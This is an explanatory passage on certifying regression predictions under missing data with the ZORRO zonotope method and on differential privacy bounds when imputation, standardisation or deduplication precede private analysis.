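ZORRO avoids much of this by writing the missing value as 2 + 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1, and keeping the symbol e through the calculation. The region of possible models is then a zonotope, a polytope in which each symbol stretches the shape in one direction. Training multiplies the symbols together, so the exact expressions grow exponentially with the number of steps. ZORRO therefore replaces the products with new, independent symbols, which makes the region somewhat too large. Careless replacement at every step could make the region grow without limit. Zhu, Feng and colleagues found a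 way to simplify the expressions so that the region settles, and a direct way to calculate the final region.

ZORRO was tested on data about 392 cars and 1,338 insurance customers. A prediction counted as robust if its range was narrow enough (for the cars, 5% of the range of labels). When only labels were uncertain, ZORRO certified far more predictions than an earlier method based on interval arithmetic. At the higher levels of uncertainty, it could still certify all predictions when the earlier method failed to certify most of them. ZORRO certified fewer predictions when the uncertainty was in a feature, the car's weight, and of a similar size. In another test, nearest-neighbour imputation filled in data that had been hidden, and the resulting estimate of a treatment effect sometimes had the wrong sign. ZORRO's region is certain to contain the true estimate if the ranges contain the true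 values.

The region becomes looser as the ranges widen, so it is least informative when much of the data is missing. A stronger ridge penalty narrows it by pulling all the possible models towards zero, though too strong a penalty worsens the predictions. Zhu, Feng and colleagues expect other types of model to be difficult. An outlier cutoff or a column selector in front of the regression would again require ZORRO to branch or widen its region.

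### Privacy guarantees and preprocessing

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from a model or statistic. In its simplest form, a randomised algorithm A satisfies it with parameter ε if

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O)

for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one row, and any set of outcomes O. A smaller ε means more privacy. The guarantee also limits poisoning, because seven altered rows can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(7ε). With ε = 0.1, that is about 2.

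These guarantees normally apply to the table that the algorithm receives. If the bank has fitted an imputer to all its rows, one raw row can change many prepared rows, and the stated ε is too low. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) cites an attack by Debenedetti and colleagues that exploited the removal of near-duplicate rows. The attack made the measured privacy parameter of a standard private training method more than five times worse.

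A crude remedy is to count every prepared row that might change. If a table has 1,000 rows and 100 gaps in one column, altering one raw row can change that row and all 100 filled entries, so ε grows about a hundredfold. But most of these changes are tiny, and Hu and colleagues get a much better bound by measuring their size. They use two quantities:

- Δ_∞ is the largest number of other prepared rows that one raw row can change.
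- Δ₂ is the furthest that any of these rows can move, in a table where every row has length at most 1.

The total movement is then at most Δ_∞ · Δ₂. The proof compares the two prepared tables through a third, which takes the altered row from the first table and all other rows from the second. The third table differs from the second in a single row, so the ordinary guarantee applies. It differs from the first in many rows, but only by a limited total distance. Hu and colleagues handle this comparison with a "smooth" form of differential privacy, in which the privacy loss depends on distance rather than on the number of changed rows. Adding the two losses gives the bound.

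For mean imputation with at most p gaps in n rows, Δ_∞ is p and Δ₂ is at most 2/(n − p). If the bank then publishes a statistic with random noise from the Laplace distribution, the real privacy parameter is at most

ε · (1 + 2p / (n − p))

when the statistic meets some standard smoothness conditions. With 100 gaps in 1,000 rows, this is only 1.22ε. With 900 gaps, it is 19ε.

Standardising columns can weaken the guarantee much more. For the same type of noise, it multiplies ε by 1 + 4/σ³, where σ is the smallest standard deviation of any column. Hu and colleagues describe the typical increase as minimal because it doesn't grow with the number of rows, but at σ = 0.5 the multiplier is 33. This also loosens the limit on how much poisoning can change the probability of an outcome. With ε = 0.1 and seven altered rows, mean imputation with 100 gaps raises that limit from a factor of 2.0 to 2.4.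 Standardisation with σ = 0.5 raises it to about 10¹⁰, which is too large to be useful.

The bound is weakest for steps whose output can change abruptly, because it relies on small movements. Hu and colleagues count removing a row as a movement of 1, far more than the 0.002 by which mean imputation moves a row in the example with 100 gaps. They describe a dataset in which no two rows are close enough to count as duplicates, but one additional row would be close to all of them. Adding that row makes the duplicate filter remove all the others, and the bound is then no better than the crude one. An outlier rule could weaken the bound in a similar way if one row shifted its cutoff past a whole group of borrowers.

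These bounds hold only for tables that meet a condition, such as having at most 300 gaps. Hu and colleagues get a guarantee for every table by using a method called propose-test-release, which they work out for principal component analysis. Applied to mean imputation, the method would count how many rows would have to change before the table broke the condition, add random noise to that count, and stop if the result was too small. With ε = 0.1 for this check and a permitted failure probability of one in a million, the noisy count would have to exceed about 145. A table with 100 gaps would pass, because 201 rows would have to change before it had more than 300. A table with 200 gaps also meets the condition, but changing 101 rows could break it, so the bank would almost certainly get no result.
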